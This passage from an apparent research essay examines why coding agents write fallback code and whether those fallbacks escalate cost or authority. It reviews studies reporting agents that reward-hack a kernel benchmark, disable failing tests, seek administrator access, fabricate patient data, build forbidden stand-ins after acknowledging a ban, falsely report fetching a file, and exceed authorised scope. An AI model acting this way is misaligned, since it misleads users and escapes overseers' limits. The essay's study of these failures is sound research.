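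Suppose a clinic's vaccine fridge has an alarm that sends messages over the clinic's own network for free. One night the fridge and the network both fail. The alarm could send a text message through a paid service for 5 cents, but nobody has approved that. Under a strict reading of the rule, the alarm could only fall back to a worse warning, such as a buzzer in an empty building, and the vaccines would spoil.

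The rule is wrong in this case. The charge is tiny, known in advance and far smaller than the loss, so the alarm should send the text and report the charge. But a general exception for emergencies would be too broad, because a coding agent could treat almost any failure as urgent. It would be better to settle the question before anyone relies on the alarm. The clinic could approve a paid channel during installation, and the alarm could be set not to start without one.

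The clinic also needs a spending limit, because a faulty sensor that triggered a text every minute would cost $72 a day, but the limit mustn't block the first message about a new fault. Sending one text immediately and then one an hour would cost about $1.20 a day. The alarm should have its own budget, because otherwise a runaway summariser could use up the money first. The text only has to say which fridge is too warm, so the program's permission to spend 5 cents on it needn't include permission to send anything about patients.

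### An authorisation service that doesn't respond

Cloudflare's Workers KV, a data store that many of its products use, began to fail within minutes of the start of Google's outage on 12 June 2025. Part of Workers KV ran on an outside cloud provider, presumably Google. One of the products that use it, Access, controls who can open a company's internal applications. Cloudflare designed Access to fail closed when it can't fetch a user's identity or the company's policy. Hartman and Desai report that Access refused every login that relied on a user's identity during the outage, which lasted about two and a half hours. Logins that used other kinds of proof, such as a token for a program, still worked.

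The rule supports refusing, because nobody had agreed to admit unidentified people, and if Access failed open, an attacker would have a good reason to cause an outage. Cloudflare's remedies were to stop depending on a single storage provider and to make the affected products more resilient. Cloudflare's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025) explains that the company had used a second provider but dropped it earlier that year to reduce complexity, knowing that this was riskier. A second copy of the data, with the same permissions enforced, lets people keep working without giving anybody more authority.

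Cloudflare did relax a different check that day: Turnstile, which tests whether a website's visitor is human. Turnstile was blocking people because it couldn't confirm their results, so staff used kill switches to let visitors through. While the switches were on, bots still couldn't pass the test to get a token, but an attacker could have used a valid token more than once. That risk was probably acceptable for a bot check, but the same decision about Access could have exposed companies' internal files.

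A program can also rely on an approval that it received before the outage, as programs on AWS's machines do with their credentials. This normally adds no authority. But if a manager withdraws somebody's access during the outage, the program can't check for the change and still lets that person in. On the page that Levchenko reproduces, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend being sceptical of any system that remembers the result of an earlier check.

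Choosing how long an approval lasts involves a trade-off. If approvals last eight hours and people renew them at evenly spread times, about 31% of users would lose access by the end of a two-and-a-half-hour outage. With one-hour approvals, everyone would lose it within the first hour. But an eight-hour approval could also let a dismissed employee keep access for most of a working day. A company might reasonably choose eight hours for the staff handbook and a few minutes for payments, but somebody has to choose before the service fails.

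Old approvals don't help a doctor who needs the records of an unconscious patient she has never treated. Refusing her could lead to the patient's death, and letting everyone in would expose every patient's records. The hospital would need an emergency override that she could use herself. It would log her name, and someone would review her access afterwards.

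## How often does agent-written code escalate when it falls back?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often agent-written fallbacks escalate. Researchers have measured how often AI-written code swallows errors, contains passwords or widens permissions, but no study seems to have compared the price, location and authority of fallbacks with those of the primary paths. The published figures are as consistent with 1% of agent-written fallbacks escalating as with 50%.

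The closest measurement is *AIRA*'s comparison of 955 files from coding agents' pull requests with 955 human-written files. The agents' files hid errors more often, but fallback problems were about equally common in both groups.

### AIRA's 15 checks

William Parris built *AIRA* to find code that hides its own failures. He suspects AI models write such code because of how companies train them. A scanner applies fixed rules to each Python, JavaScript or TypeScript file. Thirteen of the 15 checks run automatically, and the other two (C07 and C12) need a person.

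| Check | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| C01 Success integrity | Code that reports success after a critical operation has failed |
| C02 Audit integrity | Audit records that can disappear without stopping the program |
| C03 Exception suppression | Code that catches errors and swallows them |
| C04 Distributed fallback | Fallbacks scattered through the code in a way that weakens its guarantees |
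| C05 Bypass paths | Settings that turn off safeguards |
| C06 Ambiguous returns | Empty values that could mean "nothing there" or "failed" |
| C07 Parallel logic | Separate paths that handle the same thing inconsistently |
| C08 Background tasks | Background work that nothing supervises |
| C09 Environment-dependent safety | Safety rules that relax on development or test machines |
| C10 Startup integrity | Programs that carry on after failing to start properly |
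| C11 Reasoning drift | Decisions that depend on settings with random results |
| C12 Lineage | Outputs that nobody can trace to a source |
| C13 Confidence | Degraded results with no sign that they are degraded |
| C14 Test coverage | Tests that cover success better than failure |
| C15 Retries | Repeated writes with no protection against doing the same thing twice |

The first check would catch, for example, a function that tries to save data, logs a warning when the save fails, and returns "ok" anyway.

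The scanner rates findings as high, medium or low severity, and it always rates those from the fallback check as low because a scattered fallback may be acceptable in context. The check also ignores price, location and credentials. The summariser with three paths would probably fail the exception check, since its catch blocks are empty, and might fail the fallback check too. The summariser would get the same results if all three models were free and ran on the firm's own server.

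### Files by agents and by people

Parris first ran a pilot on 600 files, with 100 agent-written and 100 human-written files in each language. The agent files came from merged pull requests in AIDev, the dataset by Li and colleagues. The human files came from repositories last changed before 2022. The scanner reported 0.267 high-severity findings per agent file and 0.203 per human file.

This gap depended heavily on a few projects. The difference was large in JavaScript (0.54 against 0.17) and almost zero in Python. The human files did worse in TypeScript, but 22 of their 32 high-severity findings were in a single file. The human files came from only 21 repositories, compared with 126 for the agents' files.

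Parris therefore built a new human group for a second comparison, matching files on language and size and taking at most four from any repository. The 955 agent files had 415 high-severity findings (0.435 per file), and the 955 human files had 231 (0.242 per file). The agents' rate was 2.3 times the human rate in Python, 1.9 times in JavaScript and 1.4 times in TypeScript.

*AIRA* also gives failure counts for six of the checks:

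| Check | Pilot, agents (of 300) | Pilot, human (of 300) | Matched, agents (of 955) | Matched, human (of 955) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception suppression | 61 | 43 | 263 | 185 |
| Distributed fallback | 14 | 12 | 33 | 35 |
| Confidence | 11 | 7 | 43 | 45 |
| Environment-dependent safety | 6 | 8 | 23 | 13 |
| Background tasks | 15 | 28 | 80 | 96 |
| Ambiguous returns | 7 | 9 | 30 | 32 |

*AIRA* doesn't state whether these are counts of files or of findings, but they are almost certainly files, each of which can have several findings. In a separate audit of six company systems, the fallback check produced 681 findings, the same as the total number of low-severity findings, so all the low-severity findings came from that check. In the matched comparison, the agents' files had 65 low-severity findings and the human files had 66. If those also came from the fallback check, the 33 and 35 must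 be the files that failed it, with about two findings each. The pilot shows the same pattern, with 24 and 23 low-severity findings but 14 and 12 failures.

On that reading, 27.5% of the agents' files suppressed exceptions, compared with 19.4% of the human files. The difference is about 8 percentage points, plus or minus roughly 4 if the files are independent. For fallbacks, the shares were 3.5% for the agents' files and 3.7% for the human files.

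The fallback result neither supports nor rules out the claim that agents write more fallbacks than people do. With so few files in each group, the true rate for agents could plausibly be anywhere from 40% lower than the human rate to 50% higher. In the counts for environment-dependent safety, the agents' files did worse in the matched comparison, by 23 to 13, but slightly better in the pilot, and chance could explain both differences.

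Agents can suppress more exceptions without writing more fallbacks, because a catch block that logs an error and carries on doesn't call anything else as a backup. If most of the extra suppression is of this kind, it makes programs less reliable but has little effect on their cost or authority. The fallback check could also be missing many fallbacks, since it relies on rough patterns in the code.

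### Problems with the comparison

Nobody seems to have checked the scanner's findings by hand, so the share of false alarms is unknown. The severity ratings are rules of thumb, and Parris warns that some of the flagged patterns aren't defects in context. False alarms would matter less if they were equally common in code written by agents and code written by people. But if agents write more try/catch blocks, the scanner has more chances to raise false alarms in their code.

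The scanner also can't identify who wrote the lines it flags, and an agent's pull request may change ten lines of a long file that people wrote. In the pilot, the human code was several years older than the agents' code, so some of the difference could reflect changes in programming habits. *AIRA* gives no dates for the human files in the matched comparison.

Matching on language and size also doesn't account for what the program does. A program that calls several outside services has more failures to handle than one that does arithmetic. The audit of the six company systems shows how much this could matter. It found about 41 fallback findings per 100 files, six times the rate in the agents' public files, and one system accounted for 585 of the 681 findings. Parris also first noticed the pattern in those systems, so they are a poor guide to other companies' code.

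The matched comparison is still decent evidence that files from agents' pull requests suppress more exceptions, because the difference also appeared in the pilot and persisted with better-chosen human files. The result would be much more convincing if a second team reproduced it with its own scanner.

### Too much error handling or too little?

Agents might be expected to wrap everything in error handling, given the complaints about needless guards. Other studies give a mixed picture.

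Columbia University's DAPLab built more than 15 applications with Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit. The researchers recorded hundreds of failures up to November 2025 and sorted them into nine patterns, one of which was error handling. They found that agents repeatedly suppressed errors instead of telling the user, and often wrote just enough error handling to keep an app running.

One example was a journal app with a button for generating an AI summary. The agent had used a placeholder key for the AI service instead of asking for a real one, so the call failed and the user saw a stock reply beginning "Today was a good day". In another, the error appeared only in the developer console, while the user's screen stayed on "Generating…".

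Both faults mislead the user, but neither costs more or uses a stronger credential. DAPLab charted which patterns appeared in which tools, but not how often, and didn't have human programmers build the same apps for comparison. The tools it tested are also a year old. Its findings agree with *AIRA*'s on suppressed errors but don't address escalation.

CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared 320 AI-assisted pull requests with 150 that people wrote alone. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports that gaps in error and exception handling were nearly twice as common in the AI-assisted ones. However, CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* counts problems per 100 pull requests, so longer pull requests will tend to have more problems even if the code is equally good. A "gap" could also be either a missing catch block or one that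 hides an error, and the two need opposite repairs.

Agents sometimes add too little error handling. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined build files, which specify how to assemble a program. Agents' changes introduced 364 problems in 66 of these files, and 63 of the problems were missing error handling.

Other studies hardly mention the subject. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) collected roughly 810 problems from project histories, conversations with AI tools and interviews with developers. Only 13 involved inadequate error handling or defensive checks. The count is low partly because people can only report problems they notice.

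*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) scanned projects before and after 1,210 bug fixes written by agents. The most common new problems included repeated text, overcomplicated functions and calls with the wrong number of inputs. None of the rules that agents broke most often was about exceptions. The study had no human comparison group. Its results also say little about escalation, because an ordinary quality scanner wouldn't normally flag a well-written call to an expensive model.

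Extra error handling can also be useful. *AdaptAgent* (2026) tested a system of AI agents that adapts existing code to a new program. The system added 106 pieces of exception handling that the human versions lacked, and 44.8% of them prevented an exception that the human version raised. This measure would count an avoided exception as a success even if the program then gave a wrong answer or the catch block called a service at ten times the price. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lists improved error handling among the ways that agents strengthen software against attack.

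Whether a fallback is silent depends partly on what the program logs. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 agent pull requests with 3,276 human ones. Agents changed logging less often than people in 58.4% of projects, but where both added logs, agents wrote 30% more per 1,000 lines of code. They logged errors in similar patterns to people. This suggests that agents' fallbacks may be no more silent than human ones, although a log entry recording a timeout wouldn't necessarily show that the next call cost more. Tests provide little reassurance. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that more than four-fifths of the lines agents put in try/catch blocks are never run by tests.

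### Passwords, permissions and prices

A few studies have measured things closer to authority and cost, but they looked at whole changes instead of fallbacks.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched the lines added by pull requests for patterns such as hard-coded passwords. These patterns appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of human ones from projects where agents also worked. Among the agents, the rate was 0.5% for Codex and Cursor and 3.3% for Claude Code, but the Claude Code figure comes from only about eight pull requests, which were much longer than the others.

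This seems to conflict with *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, in which a scanner found far more hard-coded credentials in Java written by one model than in Java written by humans. One possible explanation is that established projects already have a proper place to keep passwords and reviewers who object when someone doesn't use it. Neither study counts default passwords separately.

The closest measure of authority comes from infrastructure code, the files that describe which servers, networks and permissions a cloud provider should set up. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) collected 349,156 pull requests to such files from January 2025 to May 2026. They separated "disclosed" agents, which are openly identified, from "silent" agents, whose work appears under a developer's or bot's name but leaves traces in the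 change history.

Language models labelled whether each change gave anyone broader access, and the researchers corrected the totals using a sample that a person had labelled. Permissions became broader in 9.8% of human pull requests, 9.5% of those by disclosed agents and 14.2% of those by silent agents. Once they allowed for labelling errors, the researchers didn't establish a difference between the silent-agent and human rates.

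Barrak and colleagues also looked for wasteful settings in 2,645 pairs of agent and human pull requests from the same repositories. Two of the agents' pull requests and four of the human ones introduced oversized servers, databases or caches. These counts are too small to show whether agents or people do this more often, but they give no sign that agents routinely choose more expensive machines.

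Most of these changes were presumably deliberate. If somebody asks an agent to let a new program read a database, the agent has to broaden a permission. A fallback that switches to an administrator's account doesn't need to change any permissions, because the account already has the ones it needs. So an agent could do well on this measure while writing many fallbacks that gain authority.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which a user or program ended up with more authority than anyone intended, and nobody could see the discrepancy. No attacker was involved, and graceful degradation after a failure was among the causes. The repairs made the systems fail closed. These cases show that ordinary engineering decisions can lead to hidden authority, but not how often they do.

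### One dataset behind many of the studies

Much of this evidence comes from the same pull requests. *AIRA*, Kraishan, Ouatiti and colleagues, Cynthia and colleagues, and Siddiq and colleagues all took their agent-written code from the AIDev dataset. Any bias in that dataset could affect all five studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had collected its own data.

AIDev contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents. Most researchers use a smaller set of 33,596 from projects with more than 100 stars, because Li and colleagues provide the changed code, reviews and related issues for those. About 65% of the smaller set is by Codex and only 459 pull requests are by Claude Code, so an average across the set mostly describes Codex.

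The AIDev dataset stops on 1 August 2025, so it doesn't cover the agents people use now. It also mainly captures agents that identify themselves. Barrak and colleagues found that, in infrastructure code, pull requests from agents that didn't identify themselves outnumbered those from agents that did by 2.6 to 1. Undisclosed agents' work might differ from what is in AIDev, perhaps because a developer has already read and corrected it. It can also be mistakenly counted as human work in comparisons, which would make agents and people look more alike than they are.

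AIDev has more than 700,000 records of changes to individual files, but no labels for fallbacks, prices or credentials. Somebody could search the records for fallbacks and label what they find.

### Why these figures don't give a rate

A fallback can escalate only if it uses a different resource from the primary path, such as another service, model, speed setting, machine or credential. The share of fallbacks that escalate is the product of two other shares:

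escalation rate = d × u

The escalation rate is d × u, where d is the share of fallbacks that use a different resource and u is the share of those that rank higher on price, location or authority. If d is 40%, the escalation rate is 10% when u is 25% and 36% when u is 90%.

None of the studies measures d. The 33 agent files that failed *AIRA*'s fallback check could include both a file that returns a stock sentence and one that sends a document to a hosted model. Measuring u would require looking up prices, finding out where each service runs and comparing the credentials' permissions, which no scanner in these studies does.

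Combining figures from different studies would be a mistake. For example, multiplying the 3.5% of agents' files that failed the fallback check by the 14.2% of silent agents' pull requests that broadened permissions wouldn't show how often fallback code escalates, because the second figure describes infrastructure changes, most of them probably intended.

The examples developers complain about suggest that d may be fairly low, since most of Goedecke's examples were simple substitutes. When a fallback uses another service, u could be high, because a backup path usually has some drawback. These are guesses from a handful of examples, and they are as consistent with an overall rate of 5% as with one of 30%.

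The share of fallbacks that escalate is also different from how often escalation happens in operation. Both steps in the summariser's chain are escalations, but on an ordinary day only 2% of documents reach the first step and 0.1% reach the second. To predict its bill, a company needs to know how often the primary path fails as well as how many of its fallbacks escalate.

### A study that would measure it

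Researchers could measure the escalation rate by collecting agent and human pull requests from the same repositories, finding the fallbacks in each, and having people label them. Recent studies show which parts are difficult.

Human pull requests suitable for comparison are hard to find. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, sampled 3,760 agent pull requests and found no suitable human match for 2,194 (58%). At that rate, a new study would need to start with more than twice as many agent pull requests as it hoped to use. Barrak and colleagues paired each agent pull request with the closest human one in time, no more than 90 days apart, and used each human pull request only once. They also searched the record of changes for traces of silent agents, which would help keep agents' work out of the human group.

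The next step is to extract each primary path together with its backup paths. Searching for catch blocks would find the summariser's chain but miss a default password after the word "or", a list of models in a gateway's settings, or a library that tries several identities. The search should include all of these and leave out examples and test code. Each chain should count once, regardless of its length, because a few long chains could otherwise dominate the result.

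Two people would then label each chain separately, recording whether each backup path's price, location and authority are higher, the same, lower or impossible to determine. They shouldn't know whether an agent or a person wrote the code, or see the pull request's description, which might influence them. Dautovi and Wu used a language model to judge whether pull requests contained evidence of testing, and concluded that its judgments partly reflected how the pull requests were presented.

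Labellers need precise instructions. Dautovi and Wu's two raters had a kappa of only 0.154, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Barrak and colleagues' raters scored 0.92 when they classified what each change did, after the researchers had tried out their categories on 180 pull requests and written 12 rules for unclear cases. Instructions for labelling fallbacks would have to cover cases such as the refund code, which skips a control without changing credentials and should have its own label.

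The raters could also write down what the task seems to need before they see the backup path, because somebody who reads the code first may accept whatever credential it uses as normal. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, used this approach to study 496 places where programs call a language model. One AI agent, which did not see the code, listed the safeguards each call needed, and another listed those the code contained. Although 82% of the places had checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% had all the safeguards they needed.

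Many permissions and negotiated prices aren't stored in the repository, so some chains will have to be labeled "impossible to determine". Researchers should report these separately. If 40 of 400 chains clearly escalate and another 60 can't be determined, the rate is between 10% and 25%. Leaving out the 60 would give a single figure of about 12%, but that assumes they escalate at the same rate as the rest.

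Language models could label far more chains than two people can, but people would still have to check a sample, including cases where the models agree. Barrak and colleagues had two models from different companies label why pull requests were rejected. By the main model's labels, 5.3% of the rejected human pull requests had never been meant for merging. After a person checked a sample, the estimate rose to 28.7%. Both models had often chosen "unclear" instead, even when they agreed.

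Researchers also need to look for fallbacks that the search missed, by reading a random sample of the pull requests in which it found nothing. Mehan and Saluja did a similar check and found retries in a third of the projects they reread. Suppose a search finds 400 chains, 10% of which escalate, and researchers estimate from the sample that it missed another 80. If 30% of the missed chains escalate, perhaps because credential chains are hard to spot, the overall rate is 64 out of 480, or about 13%.

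Some fallbacks that look like escalations may never work, for instance because a key has expired. When Weng and colleagues ran programs to test 60 suspected weaknesses, 38 of the weaknesses took effect. Researchers could check a small share of the fallback chains by deliberately breaking the primary path and recording which service and credential the program uses next.

The number of chains determines how precise the answer can be. If the true rate is p and the study labels n independent chains, the 95% margin of error is about:

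1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the true rate is 10% and the study covers 400 chains, the margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, so the study would usually report a rate between 7% and 13%.

Chains from one repository aren't independent, since the same team tends to use the same services and keys. If each repository supplies m chains and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With five chains per repository and a ρ of 0.2, it widens from 2.9 to 3.9 points. Nearly a quarter of the pull requests that Dautovi and Wu scored came from one repository, so limiting the number from each repository would help.

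To find 400 chains, researchers would have to scan about 11,400 agent-written files if only 3.5% contain a usable example, as in *AIRA*'s matched comparison. A broader search would probably find more fallbacks per file, though.

Comparing agents with people requires a larger study. If 15% of agents' fallbacks escalate and 10% of people's do, a study needs about 680 independent chains in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the same clustering as before, it needs about 1,230 in each.

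## Why do coding agents write fallbacks?

Nobody knows how often agents' fallbacks increase cost or authority, but knowing why agents write them could help us judge whether such increases are likely. Goedecke has seen Claude Code, Codex and Copilot add fallbacks he didn't ask for, such as alphabetical grouping in case his wiki's clustering method fails.

He finds this most frustrating in prototypes. Developers can remove a fallback from production code before they submit it, but they usually judge a prototype by its results without reading every line. If the clustering crashes and the fallback's alphabetical groups look poor, a developer might abandon a good idea without knowing that it was never tested.

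There are at least three plausible explanations, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training reward: code that finishes scores better than code that stops | Fallbacks become more common during training, especially if the scoring can't distinguish a backup's result from the real one |
| Imitation: models copy the human code they learned from | Agents write about as many fallbacks as people do, and models write them before any reward training |
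| Working environment: the agent lacks a network connection or a password, so the primary path fails while it works | Agents write more fallbacks in restricted environments than in ones where everything works |

All three explanations could be true at once. Training can only reinforce fallbacks that a model already writes sometimes, perhaps because people write them, and a fallback only helps the model's score when something fails.

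Goedecke also considers whether a hidden vendor instruction is responsible. OpenAI's recommended prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex is evidence against this, since it forbids such fallbacks. But the prompt also tells the agent to persist until it has fully handled the task, which an agent could read as a reason to add a fallback.

### Rewarding code that finishes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Goedecke's best guess is that code with fallbacks succeeds more often, so models learn to include them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) also blamed reinforcement learning, writing that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions".

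In *AIRA*, Parris uses the name Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis for the idea that training gradually favours code that hides its failures. He argues that this happens because people who rate a model's code penalise a crash more heavily than a wrong or degraded result, and because many ratings depend on whether a script runs to completion in a simple test environment.

All three explanations are guesses based on experience. *AIRA*'s data can't isolate the effect of reward, because it compares agents' code with people's code, not one model's code before and after training. Parris lists the latter comparison as future work.

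There is more direct evidence from a training run. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained models to write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. Each task supplied a working reference version and asked for a faster one. In early experiments with a small model, the researchers often saw it call the reference version instead of writing a kernel, sometimes through a try/catch block. In outline, such a fallback looks like this:

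```
try {
  return newKernel(data)
} catch (error) {
  return referenceVersion(data)
}
```

Training with the final scoring formula would reinforce writing fallbacks. A wrong kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to the reference. If the new kernel crashes, the fallback returns the right answer at about the reference speed, so the submission scores about 1.3.

Training then compares attempts at the same task, in groups of 16 in the simpler version of the method, using this formula:

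advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

The advantage determines how strongly training pushes the model towards an attempt. If 15 attempts score 0 and one fallback scores 1.3, the fallback's advantage is about 3.9. If eight of the 16 attempts had scored 1.3 and the rest 0, each of those eight would have an advantage of only 1. Training therefore pushes the model unusually strongly towards a fallback when the task is too hard for it to solve properly. Baronio and colleagues give the same explanation.

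The researchers switched to a more capable model, but it still left the hardest parts of some tasks to the reference library. They then gave a score of zero to any answer that used that library's ready-made functions. This shows that reward can reinforce a fallback when the grader accepts its result, but not how much of the habit in commercial agents comes from reward, since the researchers didn't report how often the small model wrote such code before and after training.

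*AIRA*'s hypothesis is about human raters, while Kevin's grader was automatic. A human rater may dislike a visible error message even when it is the right response, but an automatic grader can be programmed to require one.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compares models early and late in training, though it measures persistence rather than error handling. The models had to write code that a proof checker would accept. Early in training, they gave up after at least 9% of failed submissions, and by the end they almost never did. Persistence is useful when the checker is strict, but with a lenient grader it could lead a model to write a fallback that passes without solving the task.

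### Copying human programmers

Language models first learn to program by predicting code that people wrote, which includes a great deal of error handling. *CatchAll* (2026) examined 3,200 Android projects and found that over 85% of the explicit exception-handling code used try/catch blocks. This figure shows that try/catch blocks are common in human code, but it doesn't measure how often the catch block calls a backup. Mehan and Saluja's survey of popular projects suggests that much of the retry code available to copy is poor.

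Imitation of human code explains the fallback counts in *AIRA* better than reward does, since agents' files and human files failed the fallback check about equally often. But agents suppressed exceptions more often than people did, which simple copying wouldn't explain. The scanner may also miss the kind of fallback Goedecke describes, a second algorithm, because it can look like ordinary code.

His examples are hard to explain by imitation alone. A person trying out a clustering method would have little reason to write an alphabetical version as well. But models also learn from tutorials and documentation, which may show more backup paths than most programmers write.

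Agents can also copy fallbacks from the project they are working on. OpenAI's Codex prompt includes an instruction to follow a project's existing patterns, so an agent that finds many broad catch blocks has some reason to add another. *AIRA* matched agent and human files from different pools of repositories, so some of the difference it found could come from the projects. Giving one agent the same task in two versions of a project, one full of fallbacks and one without any, would directly test whether the existing code affects how many it writes.

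### Working with something missing

Agents may write fallbacks because of their working environment, but this is still a conjecture. No published experiment seems to have compared the fallbacks that the same agent writes with and without a network connection. But agents do often work with restricted network access. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes, or isolated test computers, that let an agent contact only the destinations a policy allows. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, uses a firewall because agents had downloaded the reference solution in 1.9% of cases.

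If an agent wrote the summariser in a sandbox like these, every call to a hosted model might fail. Returning a stock sentence from the catch block would let the agent's test pass. The hosted model might work on the user's machine, but the fallback would still be in the code.

The restrictions can also distort the reward. If a project doesn't build properly and the grader gives every failure a zero, an agent that honestly reports the problem scores no better than one that submits a bad patch, and only an agent that works around the broken setup could score higher. *LEGO-RL* avoids this by reporting setup failures separately instead of scoring them as zero.

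In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when something is broken. They took 102 solvable repair tasks and introduced twelve faults, such as making the source files read-only or removing a library. Eight models attempted the tasks, with a limit of 80 steps. Six of the faults needed outside help. When agents faced one of these, they typically had enough evidence that they were stuck after seven or eight steps, but made another 39 tool calls on average. About a third of the runs reached the limit, although agents could have stopped and marked their work as unverified.

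In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash couldn't edit a folder that belonged to the machine's administrator. It tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test and kept working until it reached the limit. Some agents made the test program load a substitute for the file they couldn't edit, which is close to what the environment explanation predicts. Chen and colleagues attribute this kind of behavior to training that rewards completion, but they tested only finished models, so their results can't separate the effect of reward from that of the environment.

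Agents also make up software or data they can't get. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that built their own replacements for software packages they couldn't obtain. In *GenoMAS* (2025), a system of agents that analyses genetic data, one agent couldn't read the patients' clinical records, so it labelled 40% of the samples as disease cases at random and gave each patient a random age between 40 and 80. The resulting table passed an automatic check, and the system saved it as usable. The agent mentioned the synthetic data in its notes, so a person who read them could have caught it.

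These cases make the conjecture more plausible, but they mostly concern what agents do during a task rather than the error handling they leave in a program. The environment also doesn't explain every fallback. The Louvain method, for example, needs no password or network connection, though it may need a library that isn't installed.

### Would any of this favour an expensive or privileged backup?

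None of the three explanations includes a direct claim that a backup would cost more or have more authority, so what follows is an inference from how each would work.

Suppose a primary path fails with probability p and its backup works with probability q. The program then returns a result with probability:

1 − p(1 − q)

If a program's primary path fails half the time and its backup is a restricted account that works 80% of the time, the program succeeds 90% of the time. With an administrator's account that works 99% of the time as the backup, it succeeds 99.5% of the time. A grader that counts only successes would favour the administrator's account, because databases refuse it less often. The success rate doesn't reflect the backup's price or the account's other permissions.

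If the grader checks only that some text came back, returning a stock sentence works even better than escalating, because it never fails. Selection for success should therefore favour escalation mainly when the grader can detect invented data. Stricter tests might make escalation more common, because they would reject invented data but still accept the output of a more expensive or privileged fallback.

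*RLPF* (2026) supports the idea that models learn to ignore drawbacks the grader doesn't measure. When the reward depended only on correctness, many of the programs that passed were slow. When speed also counted, the trained model favoured faster programs among the correct ones. A similar penalty for price or unnecessary permissions might discourage fallbacks that increase them, but *RLPF* didn't test that.

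Escalation also requires access to a more expensive or privileged option. A sandbox with no network and no administrator's key gives a model little chance to learn that such fallbacks work, so training there would probably favour stock replies and simple algorithms. That fits most of Goedecke's examples. A developer's laptop, however, may hold keys to paid services and a login with broad access. An agent working there might find that its test passes only with the developer's login, and leave that login in the program as a fallback.

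Some evidence suggests that agents seek more authority when they are stuck. Chen and colleagues counted unsafe requests, including attempts to guess passwords, read protected credentials or tamper with tests. When faults needed outside help, Gemini 3.5 Flash made such requests in 18.0% of runs, compared with about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures include test tampering, so they overstate how often agents sought credentials.

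OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope on difficult or impossible tasks. Without the safeguards used in production, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. This is one test of agents' actions, but it suggests that the tendency can change greatly between models, so a habit developers saw in an older agent may not persist in its successor.

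An agent can also use a more remote source just because it is the next one to try. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes an agent running GPT-5 that had to analyse a data file at a web address. The file was missing, so the agent asked Google for a cached copy. It received an ordinary web page, analysed the page's code as if it were the data, and reported that it had fetched the file. Google's servers were more remote in that they involved another company, but nothing suggests that the agent preferred them for that reason.

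### Do instructions help?

No one appears to have published a measurement of how well an instruction such as "do not write fallback code" works, so the evidence is anecdotal. Goedecke mentions a discussion in which users of the coding tool Cursor reportedly found that the instruction works if they repeat it several times in capitals. Someone who replied to Karpathy wrote that models insert fake values to keep a function from failing, and that he has to tell them errors are acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic publish sample instructions against needless fallbacks but don't report how much these instructions help.

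Researchers have tested the effect of instructions on related problems. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned wrong data with a warning attached. The agents often gave a number anyway, but did so far less often when a short prompt allowed them to answer "cannot be determined". *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for coding problems with no honest solution, with and without a prompt against cheating. Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking a person for help and told them to use it when they couldn't fix a fault themselves.

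| Change | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to answer "cannot be determined" | Wrong answers after a warning | 70.1% | 18.2% |
| Prompt against cheating | Cheating on impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Help tool and instructions | Runs that reached the step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Help tool and instructions | Runs with unsafe requests after the agent had enough evidence to stop | 3.89% | 0.68% |

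The large improvements came from giving agents an acceptable way to stop, while the prompt against cheating roughly halved the problem. The tests used different models and tasks, so they are only weak evidence that permission to stop works better than a ban on cheating. Chen and colleagues also added the tool and the instructions together, so we can't tell from their experiment which one helped.

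An agent can acknowledge a ban and still break it. The instructions in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* forbade stand-ins for missing packages. In two logged runs, agents acknowledged the rule and then built a stand-in anyway, one of them after checking whether it could get the real package. The agents described the stand-in as part of the expected setup. These runs were selected as examples, so they don't show how often this happens, and what an agent writes before acting may not be what caused the action.

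Results also vary between models. With the help tool, Kimi K2.5 reached the step limit 73 percentage points less often, but Qwen3-Coder 30B asked for help in only about a fifth of the runs where it needed it. With the tool, agents also gave up in ten runs on temporary faults that would have cleared after another attempt. An instruction against fallbacks could similarly lead an agent to leave out a useful retry.

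An instruction that only bans fake data still allows an agent to write fallbacks that use costlier services or credentials with more authority. A more complete instruction would tell the agent to report the failure and to ask before adding any service or credential that the primary path doesn't use. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without the instruction, then comparing the services and credentials in the code it writes.

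## How can reviewers find an escalating fallback?

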